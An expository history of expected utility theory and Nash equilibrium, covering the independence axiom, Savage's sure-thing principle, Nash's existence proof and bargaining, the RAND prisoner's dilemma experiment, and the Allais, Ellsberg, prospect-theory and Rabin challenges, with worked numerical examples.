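Suppose another set of utilities, *v*, also predicts all of Dana's choices when averaged. Since she is indifferent between *x* and G(*u*(*x*)), the two must have the same average under *v*:

*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*)*v*(*b*) + (1 − *u*(*x*))*v*(*w*) = [*v*(*b*) − *v*(*w*)]*u*(*x*) + *v*(*w*)

So *v* is *u* multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. If Dana's utilities were 60, 45 and 10 instead of 1, 0.7 and 0, package A would score 42 and package B 41, and she would still choose A. The ratio of 60 to 10 depends on where the scale starts, so it does not show that Paris is six times as good as home. But the gap between home and London is 70% of the gap between home and Paris on every permitted scale.

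Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, called utility "measurable" in this sense. A year later, he pointed out that the advice to maximize expected utility is inconsistent if people may change the utilities in any other way. For instance, if Dana squared hers, she would get 1, 0.49 and 0. The trips would stay in the same order, but the new utilities would imply that she prefers a 60% chance of Paris to London for certain, when she actually prefers London.

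The theorem answers the objection economists raised in the 1930s. If tea, coffee and water have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for one person and 100, 2 and 1 for another, then on a scale where tea is 1 and water is 0, coffee is 0.5 for the first person and about 0.01 for the second. An economist can tell the two people apart by offering them gambles over the drinks as well as the drinks themselves.

### How independence came to light

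The 1944 book did not list independence among its axioms, although the theorem fails without it. In the book's axioms, a utility corresponds to a class of equally good lotteries, such as everything that Dana finds as good as London. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed these classes using probabilities, and Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that independence was implicit in this step.

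A physicist can add masses because swapping one object for another of equal mass never changes the total, as many experiments have confirmed. Similarly, mixing classes of equally good lotteries makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture. This assumption is called independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed "good empirical evidence" that people can combine imagined events with probabilities, and concluded that people must be able to combine utilities with probabilities too. That does not follow. Their mathematics was correct, but independence was easy to miss and hard to test because observers see people choose between individual lotteries, not classes of them.

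The theorem's proof relied on a hidden assumption, independence, which misled good readers. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage claimed that two weaker conditions were enough to prove the theorem. Norman Dalkey, at the RAND Corporation, explained the hidden assumption in a memo in December 1949, but few people noticed. The statistician Herman Rubin stated independence in a working paper the same year.

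Marschak and Nash published the first statements of the condition in April 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed it as a discovery. It was Marschak's fourth postulate and the fifth assumption in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), a paper on how two people divide a gain. Nash assumed that if *A* and *B* are equally desirable, then a gamble between *A* and *C* is as desirable as the same gamble with *B* in place of *A*.

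Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility*, argue that Marschak's version grew out of conversations at the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute, and that Nash probably reached his alone. They rely partly on letters that Wakker (2015) describes in *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence*. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1992 that "Nash was a loner" and that he knew of no influences on Nash. Nash told Wakker in 1998 that he had thought the condition was already known. Recollections from more than forty years later cannot prove that nobody had mentioned it to him. He may have read it into the 1944 book, where it was implicit.

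Samuelson was the theory's most formidable critic. According to Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016), he wrote three papers attacking the axioms between mid-April and early May 1950, but was a firm supporter by 1952. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post based on Moscati's article, attributes his change of mind to one sentence in a letter from Savage, who wrote that if action II turns out at least as well as action I in every possible event, and better in some event, then any sane person prefers II. Fishburn and Wakker also credit Savage, but for an argument about bets. They add that Samuelson later found a reason he liked better, which was that the outcomes of a lottery are mutually exclusive.

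Savage's seemingly obvious sentence leads to the controversial independence axiom only if a ticket for a further lottery can count as the result of an action. Suppose the travel agencies first draw lots to decide who gets the vouchers. A customer who draws vouchers is equally well off at either agency, and one who does not is better off with the ticket to Paris, so the Paris agency is at least as good in both events and better in one. A critic of independence can accept Savage's principle for final outcomes but deny it for lottery tickets, arguing that people may value a ticket differently depending on what else they might have won.

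In 1952 the French economist Edmond Malinvaud, in a short note, traced the independence assumption to the book's use of indifference classes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to the third edition, in 1953, that their discussion had already addressed the issue, but they still did not list independence as an axiom. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had used an equivalent condition in 1931 to describe a family of averages, but he did not apply it to choices under risk.

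Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, checked a proof of the theorem with Lean, a computer program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before. Lean would reject a proof that relied on an unstated assumption like the one of 1944. But it does not check whether the axioms entered are the ones intended. Li's printed continuity axiom applies even when the middle lottery *q* is the same as the best one, *p*. In that case it requires some mixture of *p* and the worse lottery *r* to be better than *p*, whereas independence implies that *p* is better than every such mixture. An agent who prefers even one lottery to another therefore cannot satisfy both axioms. Jensen's version avoids the contradiction by applying continuity only when *p* ≻ *q* ≻ *r*.

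### Savage derives the probabilities too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. This suits a raffle with 10,000 tickets, but not an operation whose chance of success nobody knows exactly. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage removed this assumption. His agent ranks acts, each of which specifies what happens in every possible state of the world.

Savage's main axiom, the sure-thing principle, was that a choice between two acts should not depend on the states in which both have the same result. Suppose a bet on a three-horse race pays $3 if the first horse wins, nothing if the second wins and $7 if the third wins. Another pays $3, $1 and $5 in the same cases. A person who prefers the first bet should still prefer it if both bets pay $4 instead of $3 when the first horse wins. Savage's own example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican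 candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

Savage inferred the agent's beliefs from preferences between bets. A person who would rather have $100 if the first horse wins than $100 if the second wins evidently thinks the first more likely to win. To turn such comparisons into numbers, Savage assumed that the agent can divide the world into events as unlikely as desired, for example by imagining a long enough series of coin tosses. If the agent's rankings also satisfy Savage's other axioms, the agent ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique except for its scale and zero point.

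The sure-thing principle alone does not separate probability from utility. As Fishburn and Wakker explain, together with standard assumptions about ordering and continuity it shows only that the value of an act is a sum with one term for each state. To split each term into a probability and a utility, Savage had to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This assumption can fail. For example, a patient about to have a dangerous operation might prefer a bet that pays if he survives to one that pays the same amount if he dies, even if he expects to die, because money would be no use to him if he died. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he expected to survive.

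If the probabilities are known and the agent cares only about the possible outcomes and how likely each is, the sure-thing principle is equivalent to independence, so any objection to one also applies to the other.

### What the utilities do not mean

Neither proof assumes that the agent does any arithmetic. Each starts with the agent's ranking and constructs numbers to fit it. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, gives the example of a five-euro ticket with one chance in 10,000 of winning a holiday in Greece. If the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and losing the five euros has a utility of −7, the expected utility of buying a ticket is about −1. A person who walks past the kiosk behaves as if they had worked this out, although they may never have thought about it. Moscati therefore treats expected utility as an "as-if" model. Some philosophers, following David Lewis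 in the 1970s, hold instead that the utilities and probabilities stand for people's actual desires and beliefs. The theorem cannot show which view is right, because it proves only that suitable numbers exist.

Other numbers would fit Dana's choices too. If an economist squared the expected utilities of her packages, they would be about 0.41 and 0.38 instead of 0.64 and 0.62, and the order would be the same. The squared values are no longer averages of the outcomes' utilities, but they describe her choices just as well. The rule that only the scale and zero point can change applies to the utilities of outcomes, and only if the economist averages them to rank the packages. The economist William Baumol called the result a "cardinal utility which is ordinal", meaning that the sizes of the gaps matter in the calculation although the theory starts from only a ranking.

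The utilities also do not measure strength of feeling. Dana's 0.7 for London combines how much she likes London with how much she dislikes taking risks. Her brother might enjoy all three outcomes as much as she does, but hate uncertainty and refuse to give up London for less than a 90% chance of Paris. His utility for London would then be 0.9. Bernoulli used a flattening curve to explain why people avoid fair bets. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the curve only describes this behavior, so it cannot explain it. Dana's utilities also cannot be compared with her brother's, because each scale has an arbitrary zero and unit.

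The axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not what the preferences are for. A miser can satisfy them, and so can someone who gives away everything they own, or someone who would rather stay at home than see Paris. Economists often assume that people want money for themselves, but that assumption is separate from the axioms.

Whoever applies the theory even chooses the list of outcomes. Suppose that instead of theater vouchers, one customer in five at each travel agency gets to watch a film set in Paris. HET Website points out that a customer who had hoped for the ticket to Paris might spend the film upset about missing the trip, and so might choose the London agency to avoid this. That choice violates independence if the film is the same outcome at both agencies. A defender of the axiom can reply that watching the film after missing Paris is a different and worse outcome than watching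 it after missing London. The reply is reasonable, but the defender has to decide in advance which differences between outcomes count. Otherwise, they could explain away any choice, and the axiom would predict nothing.

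## Nash equilibrium, 1950–1953

The 1944 book had no method for analyzing a few rival firms that each decide alone. John Nash supplied one within fourteen months of arriving at Princeton as a graduate student in September 1948, as his fellow student Harold Kuhn recalled at a Nobel seminar (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). The one-page *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Economists now call such a combination a Nash equilibrium.

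### Two small games

Let *s* be a combination of mixed strategies, one for each player, and let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be player *i*'s expected utility when everyone follows it. Write (*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for the same combination except that player *i* switches to *t*ᵢ. Then *s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every strategy *t*ᵢ that player could use,

*u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).

A strategy is a best reply to the opponents' strategies if no other strategy does better against them. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies.

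The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two prisoners in separate cells, and each must either stay silent, which helps the other, or confess and blame the other. Economists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". Nash's longer paper, *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), has an example with payoffs of this kind, but without the story. Each table entry gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

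| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| Player 1 defects | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gains 10 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 loses 1 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. Player 1 therefore always does better by defecting, and so does player 2. The only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for both to defect. Each then loses 1, although each would gain 1 if both cooperated.

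In a second game, two firms must each choose a plug design, A or B, and both lose money if the designs differ. The payoffs again come from one of Nash's 1951 examples, and the firms are invented.

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses A | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| Firm 1 chooses B | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

The game has one equilibrium where both firms choose A, another where both choose B, and a third in mixed strategies. Suppose firm 2 chooses A with probability *q*. Firm 1 then averages 2*q* − 1 from A and 2 − 6*q* from B, and these are equal when *q* = 3/8. Similarly, firm 2 is indifferent when firm 1 chooses A with probability 1/4. If both firms use these probabilities, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, but each loses 1/4 on average, so both do worse than if they had both chosen A or both chosen B. Nash remarked that "empirical tests" favored the equilibrium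 where both choose A, but he did not describe the tests.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

In the plug game, each combination of mixed strategies is a point in a square, with coordinates *p*, the probability that firm 1 chooses A, and *q*, the probability that firm 2 does. Larger games need more dimensions, but the set of all combinations is always bounded and convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside the set.

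Nash matched each point with the set of points that "counter" it. One point counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. For example, if *p* and *q* are both 1/2, each firm does better with A, so the only countering point is (1, 1). An equilibrium is a point that counters itself. Nash proved that one exists by checking two properties of the countering sets.

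The first is convexity, meaning that if two points counter the same point, so does every point on the line between them. Suppose A and B are equally good replies for firm 1. Its expected utility from mixing them is a weighted average of two equal numbers, so every mixture is just as good. Here Nash relied on the independence axiom. A player who violates the axiom might like A and B equally but dislike tossing a coin between them. That player's best replies would be A and B alone, and in 1990 the economist Vincent Crawford showed that games between such players may have no equilibrium.

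The second property is that if a sequence of points converges to *P*, and points that counter them converge to *Q*, then *Q* counters *P*. This follows because expected utility changes continuously with the probabilities, so the limit of best replies cannot be a worse reply to *P* than some other reply.

In 1941 the Japanese mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved that any rule with these two properties, on a block of this kind, sends some point to a set that contains it. Such a point, called a fixed point, is an equilibrium here.

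A drawing of the square makes the theorem plausible. Firm 1's best reply is *p* = 0 when *q* is below 3/8 and *p* = 1 when *q* is above it. At 3/8 every *p* is a best reply, so a straight segment joins the two parts into one unbroken path across the square. Firm 2's best replies form another unbroken path between the other two sides, so the two paths must cross. In this game they cross three times. In Moriarty's pursuit of Holmes they cross only once, partway along both joining segments. Without mixtures those segments would be missing, and the paths would not meet.

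In his 1950 paper, Nash thanks the mathematician David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem. In 1951 Nash replaced it with an older theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which covers continuous rules that send each point to a single point. Nash's rule raises the probability of every strategy that would earn more than the player's current average, then scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With *p* and *q* both at 1/2, it moves them to 2/3 and 3/4. Every player uses at least one strategy that earns no more than the average, and the rule would lower that strategy's probability if any other strategy earned more than the average. At a fixed point the rule changes no probabilities, so no strategy can earn more than the average, and the point is an equilibrium.

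### The minimax theorem as a special case

Suppose a two-person zero-sum game has an equilibrium (*p*\*, *q*\*) in which the maximizer's average payoff is *v*. Because the maximizer cannot gain by switching, *q*\* limits the maximizer to at most *v*. Because the minimizer cannot gain by switching, *p*\* guarantees the maximizer at least *v*. The most the maximizer can guarantee is therefore at least *v*, and the lowest limit the minimizer can impose is at most *v*. The first can never exceed the second, so both equal *v*, which is von Neumann's theorem of 1928. In the Holmes–Moriarty game, Moriarty's 60% chance of going to Dover and Holmes's 40% chance form a Nash equilibrium.

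Equilibria of zero-sum games have two useful properties that need not hold in other games. First, if a zero-sum game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and the players still reach an equilibrium if each takes a strategy from a different one. In the plug game, combining strategies from different equilibria produces mismatched designs. Second, an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game protects a player whatever the opponent does, as Holmes's mixture protects him against Moriarty. Firm 1, however, can lose 4 by playing its part in the equilibrium it prefers. Giocoli's *Nash Equilibrium* (2004) stresses that a minimax player need not predict anything about the opponent, but Nash's players must predict each other correctly.

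### Bargaining as a game

In separate work on agreements, Nash solved a problem the 1944 book had left open, the price of a house worth 200 to its owner and 300 to the only buyer. He required that the bargain leave no deal that both would prefer, treat players in identical positions alike, not depend on the scale used to measure either player's utility, and stay the same if some rejected deals become unavailable. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximize the product of the two players' gains in utility. If both care only about the average amount of money, the price is 250. If the buyer's utility is instead the square root of the gain, the price rises to about 267, because a buyer who is more afraid of risk has a weaker position.

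In the 1951 paper Nash proposed treating negotiation as a game without binding agreements, in which offers and threats are moves. A 1953 paper carried this out for two players. Each states a demand, and if the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Every exact division of the gain is an equilibrium of that game, so Nash made the players slightly unsure which demands were compatible, then let the uncertainty shrink to zero. The remaining equilibria converged to the division that maximizes the product of the players' utility gains. The advantage, as the economist Eric van Damme said at the 1994 seminar, is that a dispute over which outcomes are reasonable becomes a dispute over whether the modeler has the rules right. Nash still needed an umpire to make players carry out their threats, since nobody would want to carry out a threat that would hurt them too once it had failed.

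### Perfect reasoners or populations that learn

The existence proof gives no reason to expect an equilibrium when people actually play. Nash's doctoral thesis, accepted in May 1950, gave two.

One reading concerns ideal reasoners who play once. Suppose there is a single correct prediction of how rational people will play, and the players can work it out. If the prediction had Moriarty doing something other than a best reply, he would know what Holmes was going to do and would depart from the prediction, refuting it. The prediction must therefore be an equilibrium. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". It also assumes that there is only one correct prediction. For the two plug manufacturers there are two obvious candidates, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

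Nash's other reading, which he called "mass action", requires no such reasoning. Suppose there are thousands of chases, each between a pursuer and a fugitive drawn at random from two large populations. Each person goes to one station, and over time people learn which station pays better on average. If more than 40% of fugitives ride on to Dover, pursuers do better there and start to switch. The proportions can stay constant only when 60% of pursuers and 40% of fugitives choose Dover. The mixed strategy describes these proportions, so no individual needs to randomize.

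The 1951 paper left this section out. At the 1994 seminar Kuhn asked Nash why, and Nash could not remember, but thought it might have been "pruned down in style" for a mathematics journal. Without it, biologists who studied animal conflict in the 1970s had to reinvent the mass-action interpretation. Giocoli argues that this interpretation was the one most likely to interest the economists of the 1950s, who wanted to know how markets reach equilibrium and largely ignored Nash's equilibrium concept.

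### A hundred rounds at RAND

In January 1950, the month Nash's one-page paper appeared, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested the idea at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. They had two colleagues play the game below a hundred times in a row. According to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993), the players communicated only their choices. The payoffs are in cents, with Row's first. The labels for the choices are modern; Flood and Dresher only numbered the choices.

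| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

This is a lopsided prisoner's dilemma. Flood and Dresher chose it as a hard test because the equilibrium pays so badly. If both players always defected, Row would finish with nothing and Column with 50 cents, compared with 50 cents for Row and a dollar for Column if both always cooperated.

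Row earned 40 cents and Column 65, which is enough to work out how often both cooperated. Let *a* be the number of rounds in which both cooperated, *b* the number in which only Column defected, *c* the number in which only Row defected, and *d* the number in which both defected. Then *a*/2 − *b* + *c* = 40, *a* + 2*b* − *c* + *d*/2 = 65, and the four numbers add up to 100. Solving these gives *a* = 60, whatever *b* is, and *c* = *b* + 10. So both players cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds, and Row defected alone ten more times than Column did. In a story reprinted by Econlib (2013), the economist Barkley Rosser identifies one player as the economist Armen Alchian. The other was a mathematician, who apparently tried to cooperate first, while Alchian was slow to respond.

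Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory.

Nash objected that the same two people had played one long game rather than a hundred separate tests of the theory. In such a game, a strategy is a complete program that includes reactions to what the other player has done. The only exact equilibrium is still to defect throughout. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Then there is nothing to protect in the 99th round either, and so on back to the start. But suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round. The most either player can gain against this strategy comes from defecting only in the last round, which earns Row 50.5 cents instead of 50, or Column 101 cents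 instead of 100. Nash called these strategies "very nearly at equilibrium", and pointed out that they are an exact equilibrium if nobody knows when the game will stop. He thought no one could reason backward through a hundred rounds. He was struck by how much money the players had wasted, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational."

Nash suggested rotating the opponents and telling the players nothing about others' choices until the end. Flood and Dresher printed the comments and kept their own interpretation.

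Nash was right about the design, and experimenters now routinely match subjects with strangers for this reason. But the exact equilibrium of the long game also predicts totals of 0 and 50 cents, so it failed as badly as the equilibrium of a single round. To explain the result, Nash had to assume that players cannot carry out the reasoning his first interpretation requires. The experiment involved only one pair of colleagues playing for less than two dollars, so little more can be concluded from it.

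The prisoner's dilemma also came from this experiment. That spring Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, was visiting Stanford and had an office in the psychology department because offices were scarce. A psychologist asked him to give a seminar, and Kuhn credits Tucker with inventing the game for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits him only with the story about prison sentences, which he told to make Flood and Dresher's game easier to follow.

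### What the players must know

Later work tested both of Nash's interpretations of equilibrium mathematically. In 1995 Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what ideal reasoners must know for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. Suppose firm 1 expects firm 2 to choose A, and firm 2 expects firm 1 to choose B. Each makes its best reply, so firm 1 chooses A, firm 2 chooses B, and both lose. This can happen even if each firm reasons correctly, knows the payoffs, and knows that the other is rational.

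Two players' expectations about each other's choices form a Nash equilibrium if both players are rational and each knows the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other expects them to do. If firm 1 knows what firm 2 expects and that firm 2 is rational, it can expect firm 2 to make only choices that are best replies to those expectations. The same is true the other way around, so the two sets of expectations are best replies to each other. The players' actions need not match this equilibrium if several replies are equally good.

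With three or more players, Giocoli reports, the players must also have started from the same probabilities, and their beliefs must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. He doubts that such demands justify equilibrium at all. Even if they do, the players coordinate because they already know each other's expectations, and the theorem leaves open how they came to know them.

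### How hard an equilibrium is to find

Ideal reasoners also have to calculate the equilibrium. Nash gave an early example of the difficulty in 1951, when he solved a three-person poker game in which each hand is a single card, high or low. The player who acts first should bet on a high card only about 31% of the time, and the player who acts last should bluff with a low card about 64% of the time if nobody has bet. The first probability is exactly (21 − √321)/10, an irrational number that a computer working with fractions can only approximate. Nash expected that much more complicated games would need approximate methods.

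Linear programming finds the equilibria of two-person zero-sum games efficiently. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that equilibria of other games are probably much harder to find. They compared the task to following a path through a huge network in which every junction has at most one way in and one way out. Anyone who starts at one end of a path must eventually reach the other, because the network is finite, but the number of junctions can grow exponentially with the length of the network's description. Problems of this type form the class PPAD. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even a close approximation to an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games.

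Most computer scientists believe that PPAD problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it. The result also concerns the hardest games of each size, and easier ones, such as the plug game, can be solved by hand. It matters most to claims about large markets, where an economist who predicts equilibrium assumes that thousands of firms reach a point that a computer might not find in a reasonable time.

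### Whether learners get there

At the 1994 seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull showed that Nash's mass-action argument holds for a wide range of learning rules, without people needing to calculate anything. Suppose people only copy strategies already in use and, whenever some strategies earn more than average, at least one of them spreads. If every strategy is present at the start and the population settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium.

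The condition that the process settles down is hard to meet. In the chase, suppose that strategies spread in proportion to how far their payoffs exceed the average, a rule that biologists use to model natural selection. When many fugitives choose Dover, pursuers move there, which drives fugitives to Canterbury. The pursuers follow them, and Dover becomes safe again. The proportions circle around 60% and 40% forever without getting closer, although their averages over time match the equilibrium.

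In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied rules by which players steadily adjust their strategies to current play, with no player's adjustment depending on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no such rule leads to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. However cleverly each player adjusts, the obstacle is the lack of information about the others' payoffs. Players who search at random and remember a few rounds can do better, but the search may take an extremely long time. In 2023 Jason Milionis and three colleagues proved that for some games no deterministic rule reaches equilibrium from every starting point, even one that uses every player's payoffs.

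Under these theorems, learning may still lead to equilibrium in many particular games, and experiments can test which. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) had people play two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, called Dumb. Each version has one equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time. Learning theory implies that players will approach equilibrium in the stable version, but will abandon Dumb and cycle among rock, paper and scissors in the unstable one. In the unstable version with high stakes, people chose Dumb less often and strayed further from equilibrium than in the other treatments, but they still chose Dumb far more often than the theory predicted.

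## Experiments against expected utility, from 1953

Nash's existence proof relied on the independence axiom. In 1952, at a conference in Paris that Savage attended, the French economist Maurice Allais argued that sensible people violate it. He published his examples the following year.

### Allais's two choices

Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million old francs, then worth roughly $285,000 and $1.4 million. Later experimenters mostly used $1 million and $5 million. A person chooses between gambles A and B, and then between C and D.

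| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A, because it is certain, and D, because 10% feels much like 11% and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices. Write *u*₅, *u*₁ and *u*₀ for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Choosing A over B requires

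*u*₁ > 0.10*u*₅ + 0.89*u*₁ + 0.01*u*₀, which simplifies to 0.11*u*₁ > 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀.

Choosing D over C requires

0.10*u*₅ + 0.90*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁ + 0.89*u*₀, which simplifies to 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁.

The two simplified inequalities contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Dislike of risk cannot explain the choices either, since a person cautious enough to take A should also take C.

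Allais had a second example, which most experimenters know in a version by the Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In 1979 they reported that 80% of their subjects preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but that 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires *u*(3,000) > 0.8*u*(4,000). The second requires 0.2*u*(4,000) > 0.25*u*(3,000), which, multiplied by four, becomes 0.8*u*(4,000) > *u*(3,000), the opposite of the first. Economists call this the common-ratio effect because both chances of winning are divided by the same number, four, in the second choice. They usually keep the name "Allais paradox" for the choices among A, B, C and D.

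### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg used a similar example to challenge Savage's theory, in which one infers an agent's probabilities from the agent's own bets. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Given a chance to win $100 by betting on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but they also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow".

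Since the prize is always $100, an agent who follows Savage's axioms bets on the event they think is more likely. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the agent's probabilities for the three colors. Preferring to bet on red rather than black implies *r* > *b*. Preferring to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" implies *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probabilities fit both preferences, so we cannot infer this person's beliefs from their choices.

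The usual explanation of Ellsberg's result is that people avoid bets with unknown odds. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) tested another explanation, that people avoid complicated bets, using lotteries that ranged from simple ones to one resembling Ellsberg's urn. They concluded that dislike of complexity has a separate effect.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. Like Bernoulli, they added up weighted values, but they changed both the values and the weights. In their theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of final wealth. For the median subject in their 1992 study, a gain of *x* dollars had the value *x*^0.88, and a loss of the same size had the value −2.25 × *x*^0.88. The factor 2.25 measures loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain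 pleases.

A weight *w*(*p*) also replaces each probability *p*:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.61, the 1992 estimate for gains, small probabilities get weights above their actual values and large ones get weights below. A 20% chance has a weight of 0.26, a 25% chance 0.29 and an 80% chance only 0.61. These weights produce the common-ratio effect. The value of $4,000 is about 1.29 times that of $3,000, so an 80% chance of $4,000 is valued less than a certain $3,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 is valued more than a 25% chance of $3,000.

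In the 1979 version, a person who followed the formula could choose a gamble that was plainly worse than another. Kahneman and Tversky removed this flaw in 1992 by giving each gain a weight equal to *w* of the chance of doing at least that well, minus *w* of the chance of doing better. The 1% chance of nothing in Allais's gamble B then has a weight of about 0.09. Taking D instead of C reduces the chance of winning from 11% to 10%, which lowers the weight on winning by only 0.009. People who follow the formula make Allais's choices if $5 million is worth between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to them as $1 million. But the 1992 value curve makes it worth 4.1 times as much, so the formula predicts that the median subject would choose B. To explain Allais's example, the value of money has to flatten much faster at millions than it did for the sums Kahneman and Tversky used.

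The formula also accounts for what they called the fourfold pattern. People take risks for unlikely gains, as when they play the lottery, and avoid the risk of unlikely losses, as when they buy insurance. But they prefer a smaller sure gain to a likely larger one, and they gamble to escape a loss that is almost certain.

### Rabin's calibration

The American economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that small bets are also a problem for expected utility. Suppose Erin, like many people, would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich or poor she was. If her utility depends on her total wealth and each extra dollar adds less utility, as Bernoulli supposed, refusing this bet has absurd consequences.

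Let *k* be the utility Erin would lose with her last $10. Since she refuses the bet, the next $11 is worth at most *k* to her. She would refuse again if she were $11 richer, so the $11 after that is worth no more than the $10 just below it, which is worth at most 10/11 as much as the first $11. Each further $11 is likewise worth at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before it, so a gain of any size is worth at most *k*(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11*k*.

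Losing the first $20 lowers Erin's utility by at least 2*k*, and each further $20 lost lowers it by at least 1.1 times as much as the $20 before. Losing $100 therefore lowers it by at least 12.2*k*, so she must refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, however large.

Rabin's result holds even if the person refuses the small bet only below some level of wealth. Under expected utility, a risk-averse person who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

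In prospect theory, Erin can refuse the small bet because losses count more than equal gains, and her refusal does not imply absurd choices about large bets. Under the 1992 estimates, she would risk $100 on a coin toss if she could win about $274 or more.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that the axioms do not require outcomes to be levels of wealth. Someone who assigns utilities to gains and losses can obey all four axioms and still refuse Erin's bet, so Rabin's result does not refute the axioms. But such a person may choose differently depending on whether the same final wealth is described as a gain from one starting point or a loss from another, which the assumption of total wealth had prevented.

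### How robust the effects are

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, gathered 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The usual pattern appeared in 38 experiments, the reverse pattern, B with C, dominated in 16, and neither dominated in 27.

Much of the difference comes from how the experiments were designed. The paradox is most common with huge imaginary prizes, a middle prize close to the top one, and odds stated as plain percentages. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk, 44% of 236 people made Allais's choices. When Conlisk broke the gambles into three steps for another 212 people, only 11% did. In a laboratory experiment with small prizes, more than 90% of Dutch students chose consistently with expected utility. The reverse pattern tends to appear when the riskier gamble splits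 its extra chances evenly between the best prize and nothing. Experimenters can't pay subjects millions, so evidence about such large sums has to come from imaginary prizes. But Blavatskyy and colleagues also found that the paradox became more common as real prizes grew, so the small-prize results do not show that it would disappear with large real prizes.

The common-ratio effect looked more robust. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) found it in 85 of 143 experiments and the reverse effect in 15. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from the 1979 paper and obtained the original results on 94% of the questions, though often more weakly. Their subjects, like the original ones, answered hypothetical questions. The study shows that the results hold across countries and decades, but leaves open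 how far they depend on how the questions are asked.

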